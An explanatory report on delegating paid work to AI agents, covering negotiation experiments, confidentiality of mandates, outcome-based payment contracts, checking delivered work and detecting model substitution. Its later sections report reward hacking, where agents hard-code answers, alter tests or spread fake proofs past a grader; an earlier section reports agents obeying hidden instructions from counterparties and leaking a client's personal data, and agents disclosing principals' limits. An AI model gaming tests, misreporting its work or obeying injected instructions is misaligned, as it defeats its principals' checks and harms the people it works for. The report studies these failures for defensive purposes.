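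first proposer's share = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

δ₁ is the first proposer's δ and δ₂ is the other party's. If the invoice company makes the first offer with a δ of 0.9 and the operator has a δ of 0.4, the company gets 0.6/0.64, or about 94% of the surplus. An impatient party accepts a small share because it loses a lot by waiting.

When the buyer has private information, each side must also work out what the other's offers reveal, so Liang and Xu used a more complex solution, the Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium. In that equilibrium, rational parties would agree after 1.25 rounds on average. Models bargaining with copies of themselves agreed 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds. They achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus before any discount for delay, and 66.2% after it. The second figure shows how the agents perform when delay is heavily penalized. It is less useful as a forecast, because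 a round between two AI agents takes seconds.

The models also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. A buyer much less patient than the seller got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. A buyer much more patient than the seller got 71%, compared with a prediction of about 91%.

More capable models increased the total value of the deals. The researchers had told every agent to reject any deal that would lose it money. The flagship models always complied, but the weakest group accepted losing deals in 19.2% of negotiations. Two older models without reasoning ability, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of these. Zhu and colleagues' weakest models also broke their limits, and Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. A few lines of code that compare the price with the limit would block such deals.

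Capability was a poorer guide to which side gained. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did better as both buyer and seller, but this pattern did not hold across providers. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, was good at creating value but kept only 27% of it when selling to other providers' flagships. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Changing the seller's provider moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. A principal therefore needs to test a negotiating agent in the role it will play, against models from other providers.

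Patience had a larger effect, about 35 points in the matches between flagships. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can make its agent more or less patient by changing a number in the instructions, however much delay actually hurts the principal. But each agent in the experiment was told both agents' numbers and had no reason to doubt them. A real counterparty could not see the principal's instructions, so the agent would have to show that it is patient by holding out.

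### Keeping to a mandate and keeping a secret

The company wants a negotiator that respects its limits as well as one that gets a good price. It might let its AI agent accept any price up to $5,000 without asking, require it to get approval for prices between $5,000 and $8,000, and forbid anything higher. In *Faithful Delegates?* (2026), Liu tested 17 freely downloadable models on mandates of this kind, in 1,435 simulated disputes and sales. To succeed, an agent had to reach an acceptable deal, or walk away if none existed. It also had to respect the principal's limits, get any approval it needed and keep confidential facts secret.

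The best model succeeded in 75% of cases and the worst in 6%. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach of duty, which a principal who checked only whether the agent closed the deal would have missed. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached after that met the old limit but not the new one.

Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it. In one billing dispute, an agent asked for a credit of $165 but said its client would file a formal complaint with the state if she got less than $145. The other side offered $145, and the two sides settled on that amount.

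Liu measured the effect of such slips with a simple rule-based agent, which on average obtained 70% of the best gain available to it. Adding one sentence that stated its limit reduced the gain to zero. With the same addition, two language models lost about 30 percentage points, counting only cases where they still reached a deal and had not revealed the limit on their own. These are worst-case figures, because Liu programmed the counterparty to exploit every disclosure by offering exactly the stated limit, which current language models often fail to do. The study also left out the most capable commercial models, which may keep secrets better.

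Liu tried remedies on only one model. Adding a checklist of duties to the agent's instructions had no significant effect. A program that blocked unauthorised agreements stopped nearly all such agreements, but it could not stop disclosures because it did not read the agent's messages.

The company is safer if it doesn't tell the agent the real limit. It can give the agent a ceiling of $5,000 and have the financial controller decide on anything higher. A lower ceiling may also make the agent bargain harder, since Zhu and colleagues' buyers won smaller discounts when they had more to spend. Discounts at the highest and lowest budgets differed by nearly nine percentage points of the retail price. But the weaker models in that study exceeded tight budgets more often than loose ones, so the company has to enforce the ceiling in the payment system as well as state it in the instructions.

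The company should also treat the counterparty's messages as possible attacks. When these messages contained hidden instructions in Liu's tests, models obeyed them in 5% to 57% of cases. One agent handed over its client's passport number and home address to satisfy a fictitious compliance check.

### Negotiated or fixed terms

Given these risks, the company could refuse to negotiate and instead publish a fixed-price contract that operators can accept or reject. This takes little effort and gives a stronger bargainer no chance to push for better terms. An agent that does not negotiate also cannot reveal its principal's limit through bargaining.

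Fixed terms waste value when the parties know different things. In Liang and Xu's market, the best order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. A seller who didn't know the level of demand and offered only a fixed order of 60 would achieve about 83% of the possible surplus when demand was high and 62% when it was low. When buyers made the opening offer, they asked for 77.8 units on average if demand was high and 41.6 if it was low, so their offers revealed much of what they knew. The seller could get part of this benefit by publishing two fixed contracts and letting the buyer choose.

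Negotiation can also improve terms other than price. Suppose an extra week would save the operator $800, by letting it run its agent when computing is cheaper, and would cost the company $200. Extending the deadline adds $600 to the surplus. If the operator lowers its price by $500 in return, each side is $300 better off. The company could not have found this exchange alone, because it did not know the operator's costs.

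Small exchanges have often not justified the time a person would need to negotiate a tailored contract. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine how AI agents that search, negotiate and transact could change markets. According to Wyse and colleagues' summary of that work, such agents might greatly reduce the cost of reaching an agreement and so make tailored contracts practical. That would strengthen the case for negotiation, but the side with the weaker agent can still do badly.

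A middle course is to negotiate under strict rules. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, compared free conversation with a protocol of formal offers. Two models reached agreement in all 30 trials under the protocol, and in about 97% and 93% of trials without it. The difference is only one or two negotiations per model, which is weak evidence on whether the rules helped.

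Restricting how agents negotiate can also favour one side. When Liang and Xu removed conversation and allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%, while results for two of Google's models shifted in the sellers' favour.

When only the price has to be settled, a sealed auction can replace haggling. In one version, the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. If three operators bid $3,000, $4,200 and $5,500, the first wins and is paid $4,200. Its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it is paid, so it has no reason to exaggerate its costs. There must be at least two independent bidders, because a lone operator could enter a second bid under another name and set its own price.

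AI bidders do not always follow this logic. Albayaydh and Zhao ran the equivalent auction for buyers, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One model bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 trials. The other usually came close but bid the exact value in only 3.3% of trials. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time, though it might not have if the valuations had been closer.

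The invoice company can combine these methods. It has good reason to fix the terms that protect it from serious harm, such as the ban on making payments and the acceptance test, and to reject any bid that changes them. Operators can then submit a sealed price for the standard contract and list changes that would make the job cheaper, such as a later deadline or a different file format. The company's staff can put a value on each change and accept the ones that save more than they cost. For a batch of 50 invoices, even this process would take too long, and a published price would be enough.

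## How can payment be tied to results when effort is hidden?

The invoice company agreed to pay $5,000 once the whole job passed its tests. Most buyers of AI work pay for something easier to count, such as tokens, hours or months of access. These payments don't depend on the quality of the work, so the operator can skimp on it without losing income.

### Paying for tokens, hours or access

Suppose 500 of the invoices are disputed, and an operator offers to work out what the company really owes on each. The operator can use a strong AI model, which costs $4 per dispute to run, or a cheap one, which costs $1. The company cannot see which one it uses. If the company pays a flat $5 per dispute, the operator earns $1 with the strong model and $4 with the cheap one. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that the cheap model is also more profitable for the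 operator whenever payment depends only on how long the service runs, as with hourly and monthly fees.

Payment by the token has this flaw too, and it also rewards long-windedness. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes five ways a dishonest provider can make its output much longer while keeping it about as useful. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that a flat subscription creates the opposite temptation, because every extra token costs the provider money and brings in none. They cite a decline in the coding agent Claude Code's performance on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. The changes saved computing, but they were also meant to make the agent faster, so they do not show that the motive was profit.

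Extra tokens are sometimes worth paying for. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models played employees who supervised a coding agent. Some were told to keep the agent working, as if their employer rewarded token use, and others to get a correct result as cheaply as possible. On a set of software repairs, the first group used 21,100 tokens per task and succeeded 48.8% of the time, while the second used 9,400 and succeeded 48.2% of the time. On the hardest repairs, however, the first group succeeded 39.8% of the time and the second only 25.0%, probably because stopping early also cut out useful revision. The simulated employees followed instructions and earned nothing, so the experiment measured how each approach affected token use and success, but not whether pay would lead employees to adopt it.

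Hourly fees for human experts may also become harder to defend. In *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing*, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026) expect consultants' internal use of AI to widen the gap between what consultants and clients know about the work. They argue that AI agents built into the client's own operations could later make results easier to measure.

Providers still charge by consumption partly because it protects them from jobs that turn out to be expensive. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the number of tokens a coding agent uses varies widely and is hard to predict, so a provider that quotes a fixed price in advance may lose money.

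### Paying for a pass

Now suppose the company can test each answer. The strong model's answers pass 90% of the time and the cheap model's 60%. If the company pays w dollars for a pass and nothing for a failure, the operator's average profit per dispute is

strong model: 0.9w − 4

cheap model: 0.6w − 1

The strong model is at least as profitable when 0.3w ≥ 3, so the company has to pay $10 per pass. Since 90% of the answers pass, it pays $9 per dispute on average. The general rule is

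payment per pass = extra cost of the strong model / extra chance of passing

The company is paying $9 for work that costs $4, and the operator keeps the other $5. Offering less would not help, because the operator earns more with the cheap model at any price below $10.

The company could get the cheap model for a flat $1, so the strong one costs it $8 more per dispute and yields 0.3 more correct answers. That pays off only if a correct answer is worth more than about $27. If the company could see which model the operator ran, it could pay just the $4, and the strong model would pay off if a correct answer were worth more than $10. When a correct answer is worth between $10 and about $27, the strong model would create more value than it costs, but the company does better by choosing the cheap one. Jensen and Meckling would count this lost value as residual loss.

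The operator's $5 profit exists because the company can withhold payment but cannot take money from the operator. Economists call this restriction limited liability. Without it, the company could pay $5 for a pass and charge $5 for a failure. The gap between the two would still be $10, so the operator would have the same reason to use the strong model, but the average payment would fall to $4. An operator could agree to such terms by putting up a bond of $5 per dispute. It would then lose the bond on one dispute in ten even when it used the strong model, so a small operator might refuse or demand a higher price.

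### Payment as a statistical test

A less accurate test makes good work more expensive. Suppose the test wrongly fails one correct answer in 12 and wrongly passes one incorrect answer in four. The strong model then passes 85% of the time and the cheap one 65%. The difference has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 20, so the company has to pay $3/0.2 = $15 per pass, or $12.75 per dispute on average. The extra $3.75 goes to the operator, whose costs have not changed.

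Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, proved a general link between such payments and hypothesis tests, which statisticians use to decide between two explanations of some data. Here the question is whether an answer came from the strong model or the cheap one, and the company treats a pass as a sign of the strong model. It can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a pass by the cheap model, with probability FP = 0.6, and a false negative is a failure by the strong model, with probability FN = 0.1. The strong model's own pass rate is the true positive rate, TP = 0.9. If b is the extra cost of the strong model, then

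lowest possible top payment = b / (1 − (FP + FN))

lowest possible average payment = b / (1 − FP/TP)

With b = $3, these come to $3/0.3 = $10 and $3/(1/3) = $9, as before. The company does not need to know the operator's exact costs, because the formulas still work if b is an upper limit on the difference.

The required payment therefore depends on how much the models' results differ, not on how hard the work is. Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of the CodeLlama model on two sets of programming problems. The easier set needed higher payments because the models' pass rates on it were closer together. Not knowing the exact costs added about 15% to the payment on both sets.

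When the evaluation gives a score instead of a pass or a failure, the contract with the lowest average payment can be risky for the operator. Saig and colleagues also used scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 had given to the answers of three Llama 2 models. The contract with the lowest average payment paid an estimated $12.20 per million tokens for output with the top score and nothing for the rest, for an average of $4.82. A contract designed to keep the top payment low paid nothing for the worst output, a base rate for most of it and a bonus for the best. It never paid more than $6.63, but its average was higher, at $5.48. A cautious operator would prefer the second contract, and the company might have to offer it to get any bids.

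### Larger batches and clients who leave

The company can also get better evidence by judging several disputes together. For a fixed number of tasks with independent results, the contract with the lowest average payment pays only if every task passes. Applied to the same two models and the accurate test, it gives these figures:

| Disputes in the batch | Payment if all pass | Average payment per dispute | Chance that an operator using the strong model earns nothing |
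|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $9.00 | 10% |
| 2 | $13.33 | $5.40 | 19% |
| 3 | $17.54 | $4.26 | 27% |
| 4 | $24.39 | $4.00 | 34% |

With four disputes, the average payment falls to the cost of the strong model and the operator's extra profit disappears. The cheap model would pass all four only 13% of the time, so the operator is no longer tempted to use it. But the operator must not learn any results until it has finished the batch, because once it knows that one answer has failed, it has no reason to do good work on the others.

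Velasevic and colleagues show that these contracts can fail when the client is free to leave. If the client cancels after the first failure, an all-or-nothing contract never pays anything, so the operator might as well use the cheap model from the start. Paying per pass fails when the client needs only one success and stops once it arrives, like someone who wants a proof of one theorem. The operator then collects $10 whichever model it uses, but reaching a pass costs it $4.44 on average with the strong model and $1.67 with the cheap one, even though the cheap one needs more attempts.

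This hurts the client more when the test is less accurate. With a perfect test, the client gets a correct answer for $10 either way and loses only some time. With the less accurate test described above, 15% of the cheap model's passing answers would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

Velasevic and colleagues propose a contract that works no matter when the client leaves. It pays a fixed sum at the end if the results so far are at least as likely with the strong model as with the cheap one. In the example, a pass is 1.5 times as likely with the strong model, and a failure is four times as likely with the cheap one. It therefore takes four passes to make up for one failure, because 1.5³ is only about 3.4, while 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. The sum has to be large enough to make using the strong model worthwhile even if the client leaves at the worst possible moment, which can make the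 contract expensive. The client also has to know both models' pass rates, although the researchers offer a rougher version that uses only a promised level of quality.

Few sellers of AI work charge for results so far. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, examined public price pages in September 2026. Of 29 products from AI companies with visible pricing, 16 were subscriptions with a usage limit and only one, from Sierra, charged by outcome. Sierra's product handles customer service, as do three other outcome-priced products that Gupta studied separately. One of them, Intercom's Fin, costs 99 cents per resolved conversation, with a minimum of 50 a month. A resolved conversation is easier to recognise than a sound analysis, but buyers still depend on the seller's definition of "resolved". If a customer gives up and closes the chat, the seller may count the conversation as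 resolved when the buyer would not.

### Paying a share of the value

A pass mark gives the operator no reason to improve work that already passes. When quality comes in degrees, the company can use a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the result's measured value. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* works out the best share when the agent secretly chooses both a model and the number of tokens to spend.

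The paper assumes that quality rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off:

quality = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the highest quality the model can approach, and k determines how fast it gets there. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, each point is worth one cent to the company, and each token costs the agent c cents. If the agent's share is α, its profit is

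αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx

The agent keeps adding tokens until the next one would bring in only what it costs, which happens when αMke^(−kx) = c. Even the first token brings in no more than αMk, so the agent does nothing unless its share exceeds the activation threshold

τ = c/(Mk)

Above that threshold, solving for x gives the agent's best token budget, and substituting it into the first formula gives the quality:

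x = ln(α/τ)/k

quality = M(1 − τ/α)

The company keeps (1 − α) of the value, which is M(1 + τ − α − τ/α). A larger share for the agent raises quality but leaves the company a smaller fraction of the value. The slope of the company's gain with respect to α is M(τ/α² − 1), which is zero when α = √τ, so the company gains most by giving the agent that share.

If M = 80, k = 0.01 and c = 0.032, the activation threshold is 0.032/0.8 = 4%, and the company's best share is √0.04 = 20%. These values are chosen more for easy arithmetic than to match real prices.

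| Agent's share | Tokens used | Quality | Company keeps | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 92 | 48.0 | 43.2 cents | 1.9 cents |
| 20% | 161 | 64.0 | 51.2 cents | 7.6 cents |
| 40% | 230 | 72.0 | 43.2 cents | 21.4 cents |
| 100% | 322 | 76.8 | 0 | 66.5 cents |

An agent that kept the full value would use twice as many tokens as one with a 20% share, and quality would rise from 64 to 76.8. The principal and agent together would gain 66.5 cents instead of 58.8, so the hidden choice of effort costs them about 12% of the possible gain.

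In theory, the company could recover this loss by selling the job to the operator for an upfront fee of almost 66.5 cents per task and letting the operator keep the whole value. The operator would then use 322 tokens, because it would bear their full cost and receive the full benefit. Limited liability rules this out, since the operator would be paying the company. The best share then goes back to 20%, with no fixed payment in either direction.

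The agent's choice of model brings a further complication. Suppose the operator also has a stronger model with M = 95 and the same k, which costs 0.0665 cents per token. Its activation threshold is 7%. For either model, the operator's profit at its best token budget is

M(α − τ − τ ln(α/τ))

The operator switches to the stronger model at a share of about 61%, where the two profits are equal. At that share, the company would keep only 33 cents, so it does better to offer 20% and accept the weaker model. Yet if one party bore all the costs and received all the benefits, the stronger model would create a total value of 70.7 cents, compared with 66.5 for the weaker one.

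### Does the formula describe real models?

The researchers tested the quality formula on six small open models, using competition mathematics problems and an exam covering many subjects. The formula fitted the measured accuracy closely, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case, where 1 is a perfect fit. They had to add a delay because a model uses some tokens before it gives any correct answers. On the mathematics problems, the delay was about 130 tokens for the smallest Llama model and about 1,000 for two DeepSeek reasoning models. An agent has to recover the cost of these tokens too, so it may need a larger share before it starts work or switches to a stronger model.

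A learning algorithm then took the agent's role. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose a model and a token budget for 16 questions, and observed its profit. With two sizes of Llama 3.2 on the mathematics problems, it learned to switch to the larger model at a share of about 41%, compared with the theory's prediction of 37%. With the two DeepSeek models, it switched at 82%, compared with a prediction of 73%. In another pairing, the predicted share was above 100%, so no linear contract would induce the agent to use the stronger model. The algorithm settled on the weaker one, as predicted.

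A second algorithm played the principal against the trained agent. It tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds and ended up close to the predicted best one, so a principal may be able to find a good share by trial and error without knowing the agent's costs.

These experiments support the mathematics for a program built to maximise profit. They are weaker evidence about real fees, because the researchers chose the token prices themselves, usually so that a switch would occur. When three large language models acted as the agent, they also favoured the stronger model more as their share rose, but spent fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

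### What strong incentives crowd out

All of these contracts pay for what the principal can measure. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond to bonuses. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, and that tying pay closely to performance on a task the employer can measure draws effort away from tasks it cannot. The usual example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so spends less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing.

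Suppose a bookkeeper on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week matching invoices and 20 hours looking for suspicious charges. Matching is worth $30 an hour to the company and looking for suspicious charges is worth $50 an hour, so the week's work is worth $1,600. The company can count matches but can't measure how carefully the bookkeeper searches. If it introduces a bonus per match, the bookkeeper might work 45 hours and spend all of them on matching. The number of matches more than doubles, but the work is now worth only $1,350, and the company also has to pay the bonus.

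An operator paid $10 for each correctly settled dispute has a similar reason to ignore whatever the test leaves out, such as a supplier that overcharges slightly on every bill. Raising the payment would make this worse, but under the pass/fail contract the company needs a high payment to get the operator to use the strong model. The company can lower the payment and accept less effort on the measured task, or widen the test to cover more of what it cares about.

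The employer can also divide the work by how easy it is to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom favour putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. The employer can then offer strong incentives in the first job without drawing effort away from the second. In the invoice job, the operator could earn money per pass for matching, while the salaried financial controller looks into unusual charges.

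When one number measures most of what the employer wants, strong incentives can work very well. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied the Safelite Glass Corporation, which installs car windows, when it switched workers from hourly wages to a payment per job. Output per worker rose by 44%, and profits also rose. Some of the increase may reflect changes in who worked there, since Lazear's theory predicted that such pay would attract more able workers. An earlier version, Lazear (1996), estimated the effect at 20% to 36% of output, depending on what the analysis held constant, and found that workers received about half of their individual productivity gains as higher wages.

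Window fitting suits payment by results because the employer can count the jobs and a customer will usually notice a leak. Bad work is less obvious when an agent settles disputed invoices.

### When the assumptions fail

These contracts assume that the principal has a sound measure of quality. Random errors in the measure make a contract more expensive, but the contract may be useless if the agent can manipulate the measure. In the simplest case, described in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an agent reports on its own work and nobody verifies the report, so any bonus for success makes it most profitable for the agent to claim success every time. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies when the principal should pay for a second, better evaluation after seeing a cheap first signal.

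The principal also needs a reasonable idea of the agent's costs, and guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. In the invoice example, the strong model costs $3 more than the cheap one. If the company thinks the difference is $4, it will pay $13.33 per pass and waste an average of $3 per dispute. If it thinks the difference is $2, it will pay only $6.67 per pass, so the operator will use the cheap model and the company will pay an average of $4 per dispute for work it could have bought for $1. A company that is unsure should therefore base the payment on the highest plausible difference, as Saig and colleagues do.

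Finally, the agent has to respond to the payment. Leaving aside whether a language model itself does so, even a profit-seeking business may not adjust to one client's contract. A provider that serves millions of users through the same system is unlikely to change how it assigns models for a single $5,000 job. Velasevic and colleagues assume that clients have enough bargaining power to set the terms, or can band together to get it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen warn that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only large customers may be able to negotiate payment by results. Payment by results is more likely to work for the invoice company if it hires a small operator that is competing for the job and can choose which model to run on each dispute.

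## How can the principal tell whether the work was done as agreed?

Suppose the operator delivers the ledger on day 28, with a note that all 10,000 invoices are reconciled. The company now begins post-delegation assurance, which is everything a principal does, after handing over a task, to establish that the agent kept the contract. The company must check whether the ledger is right, whether the operator worked as promised, and whether the result serves the goal behind the job.

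Work can succeed in one respect and fail in another. The ledger may be right even though the operator ran a cheaper model than it promised, or sent the scans to a firm the company had not approved. An operator can also keep every promise about its methods while its model misreads invoices. And even an accurate, honestly produced ledger does not serve the company's interests if it leads the company to pay a fraudster.

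The available methods answer different questions:

| Method | Is the output right? | Did the agent work as promised? | Does the result serve the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | Yes, for what the test covers | No | Only as far as the test captures the goal |
| Audit by a person | Yes, for the items examined | Partly, from records the agent cannot alter | Often, if the auditor knows the goal |
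| AI judge | Often, with some errors | Partly, from the same records | Sometimes, if it has the goal in writing |
| Repeating the work | Yes, if the errors are independent | No | No |
| Cryptographic proof of a computation | No | Yes, for the model and its input | No |
| Secure hardware | No | Yes, for the software that ran | No |

### Agents that pass without doing the work

A coding agent can pass an acceptance test by writing the expected answer into its program instead of computing it, or by altering the test. Researchers call this reward hacking.

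*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the faulty test.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. In a later experiment, some agents also read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of these 68 agents, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that did not read the sentence. The invoice contract contains almost the same sentence, as do most contracts with an acceptance test.

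Cheating also spread between agents. Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. They may have learned from the record how to cheat, as well as that cheating was acceptable, since even a rejected cheat shows how to get past the test.

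Warnings from honest agents worked better. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem, 70% cheated again. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents with no such history.

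The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a principal cannot rely on an agent's brand alone. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the figures do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

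The technology site tbreak reports a Google DeepMind case in which no cheat was planted. A group of AI agents had genuinely solved 37 problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the group used fake proofs to pass the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the fakes or filing complaints, but they could not stop the others.

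The invoice company should treat a sudden jump in speed as a reason to look closer, and give agents a way to report problems to someone who can stop the work. The contract should also let an agent challenge a test without losing money. If one of the 25 planted duplicates is really a genuine second order, an honest agent will fail the test, while one that has learned to recognise the planted copies will pass.

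### Auditors and AI judges

An auditor traces a sample of ledger entries back to their invoices, orders and delivery notes, and may ask suppliers to confirm what the company owes them. Someone who knows why the company wanted the ledger may also notice a problem that nobody thought to test for.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, note that AI agents work well in software because programs can verify the results and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to verify the work. A principal who delegates legal research may therefore spend much of the money saved on reviewing the results.

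To find out how the agent worked, the auditor needs records that the agent could not write or edit. Suppose the agent reports that it compared every invoice with its delivery note, but the company's file server shows that the agent opened only 3,100 of the 10,000 notes. The auditor then knows the report is false without checking any entries. The operator's logs would be weaker evidence, because an operator that skipped work could also change the logs.

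An AI judge is a language model that reads and grades the work. It can read all 10,000 entries, which no auditor could do at a reasonable price. How many problems it finds depends on what it knows about the requirements. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs, each of which made a program break a rule it was supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them when it was given only the code, and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule.

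Newer models found more bugs from the code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models found none, one and five respectively.

In these tests, the model had to support its judgment with an input that produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions of the program, which a simple comparison could confirm. The company can set a similar rule for its ledger. The judge must name the invoice, the field and the two conflicting values, rather than just grade an entry as "probably wrong", so that a clerk can confirm the error in seconds.

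Testing a judge on known bugs does not measure how often it rejects good work, and false alarms can outnumber real errors when errors are rare. Suppose a judge catches 95% of wrong entries and flags 5% of correct ones. If 200 of the 10,000 entries are wrong, it flags 190 of them along with 490 correct ones, so only 28% of its flags are right. The flags are still useful, because the staff have 680 entries to examine instead of 10,000. But the judge misses ten errors, and deducting money for every flag would be unfair to the operator.

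The judge should also run on a different model from the agent's, because a model that misreads a supplier's unusual date format will probably approve the same misreading in the agent's work.

### Repeating the work

The principal can also have several parties do the same work independently and compare their answers. If three operators each misread 2% of invoices, and their errors are independent, at least two of them will misread the same invoice in only about 12 of every 10,000 cases, compared with 200 for one operator. Even on those 12, they may give different wrong answers, which would alert the company.

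The method costs three times as much and works only if the operators are independent. Three operators that rent the same model may make the same mistakes, and an operator that can see another's answers can copy them. The company should collect all the answers before revealing any.

The answers also have to be comparable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to two small open models through several providers and ran the same models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, even with a setting that is supposed to make the model choose its most likely next word every time. Differences in software and hardware were probably the reason. Honest operators can agree on an invoice's date and total but word their answers differently, so a principal that requires identical text will accuse honest operators.

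### Proofs that a program behaves correctly

When the delegated work is software, formal verification is a much stronger check than testing. It proves mathematically that the program has a stated property for every input within set limits, whereas a test runs the program on only some inputs. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude began with existing tests that feed a program many generated inputs. It turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls the libraries, would not crash under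 stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input.

The principal can rely on such a proof without understanding it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how this works with Lean, another widely used proof language. A small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Programmers have written several versions of it in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician found with Claude's help, ran to about 17 million lines. Lean's checker could confirm it even though no person could read it.

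The principal still has to read the specification. Anthropic's guarantees cover only the stated properties, for single-threaded programs on one type of processor in a simulated environment. A proof that an image decoder never crashes does not show that it displays the right picture. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification services, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that verified software can still surprise its designers once people start using it.

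For example, the operator might prove that its program never posts the same invoice number twice. If a supplier sends a second copy of an invoice with a space typed into the number, the program treats it as a new invoice and the company pays twice, even though the proof is still valid.

### Which model did the work?

So far the company has learned about the ledger but very little about the model that produced it. The operator may have secretly run a cheaper model than the one the client pays for, which is called model substitution.

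Cai and colleagues tried several ways to detect from a model's answers whether the provider had substituted another model. Asking the model what it is does not work well, because the provider can instruct it to give another name. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style could usually tell different models apart, but they did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model, which stores its numbers less precisely and costs less to run. Exam results were little help either, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a broad exam and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

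A provider can also substitute another model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues used a statistical test that compares two collections of answers. When a provider replaced 20% of the answers with those of a compressed model, the test flagged it no more often than it would flag an honest provider. A provider might also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible word are much more informative than its answers alone, but many providers withhold them.

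Some unofficial resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 models sold by three such resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of the questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a service sold as GPT-5 whose answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Such matches are statistical, so they are evidence of substitution but not proof. The findings also provide little evidence about official providers, whose services Zhang and colleagues used as the standard of comparison.

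Detection of model substitution has improved since Cai and colleagues' study. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a model by its answers to questions about facts at the edge of what it knows. A model tends to give the same answer to such a question every time, even if it is wrong, while other models often give a different one. The method caught all 155 substitutions in a test with 16 models and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. Checking a service sold as GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents. In a check of 28 real services, seven gave answers that did not fit the advertised model.

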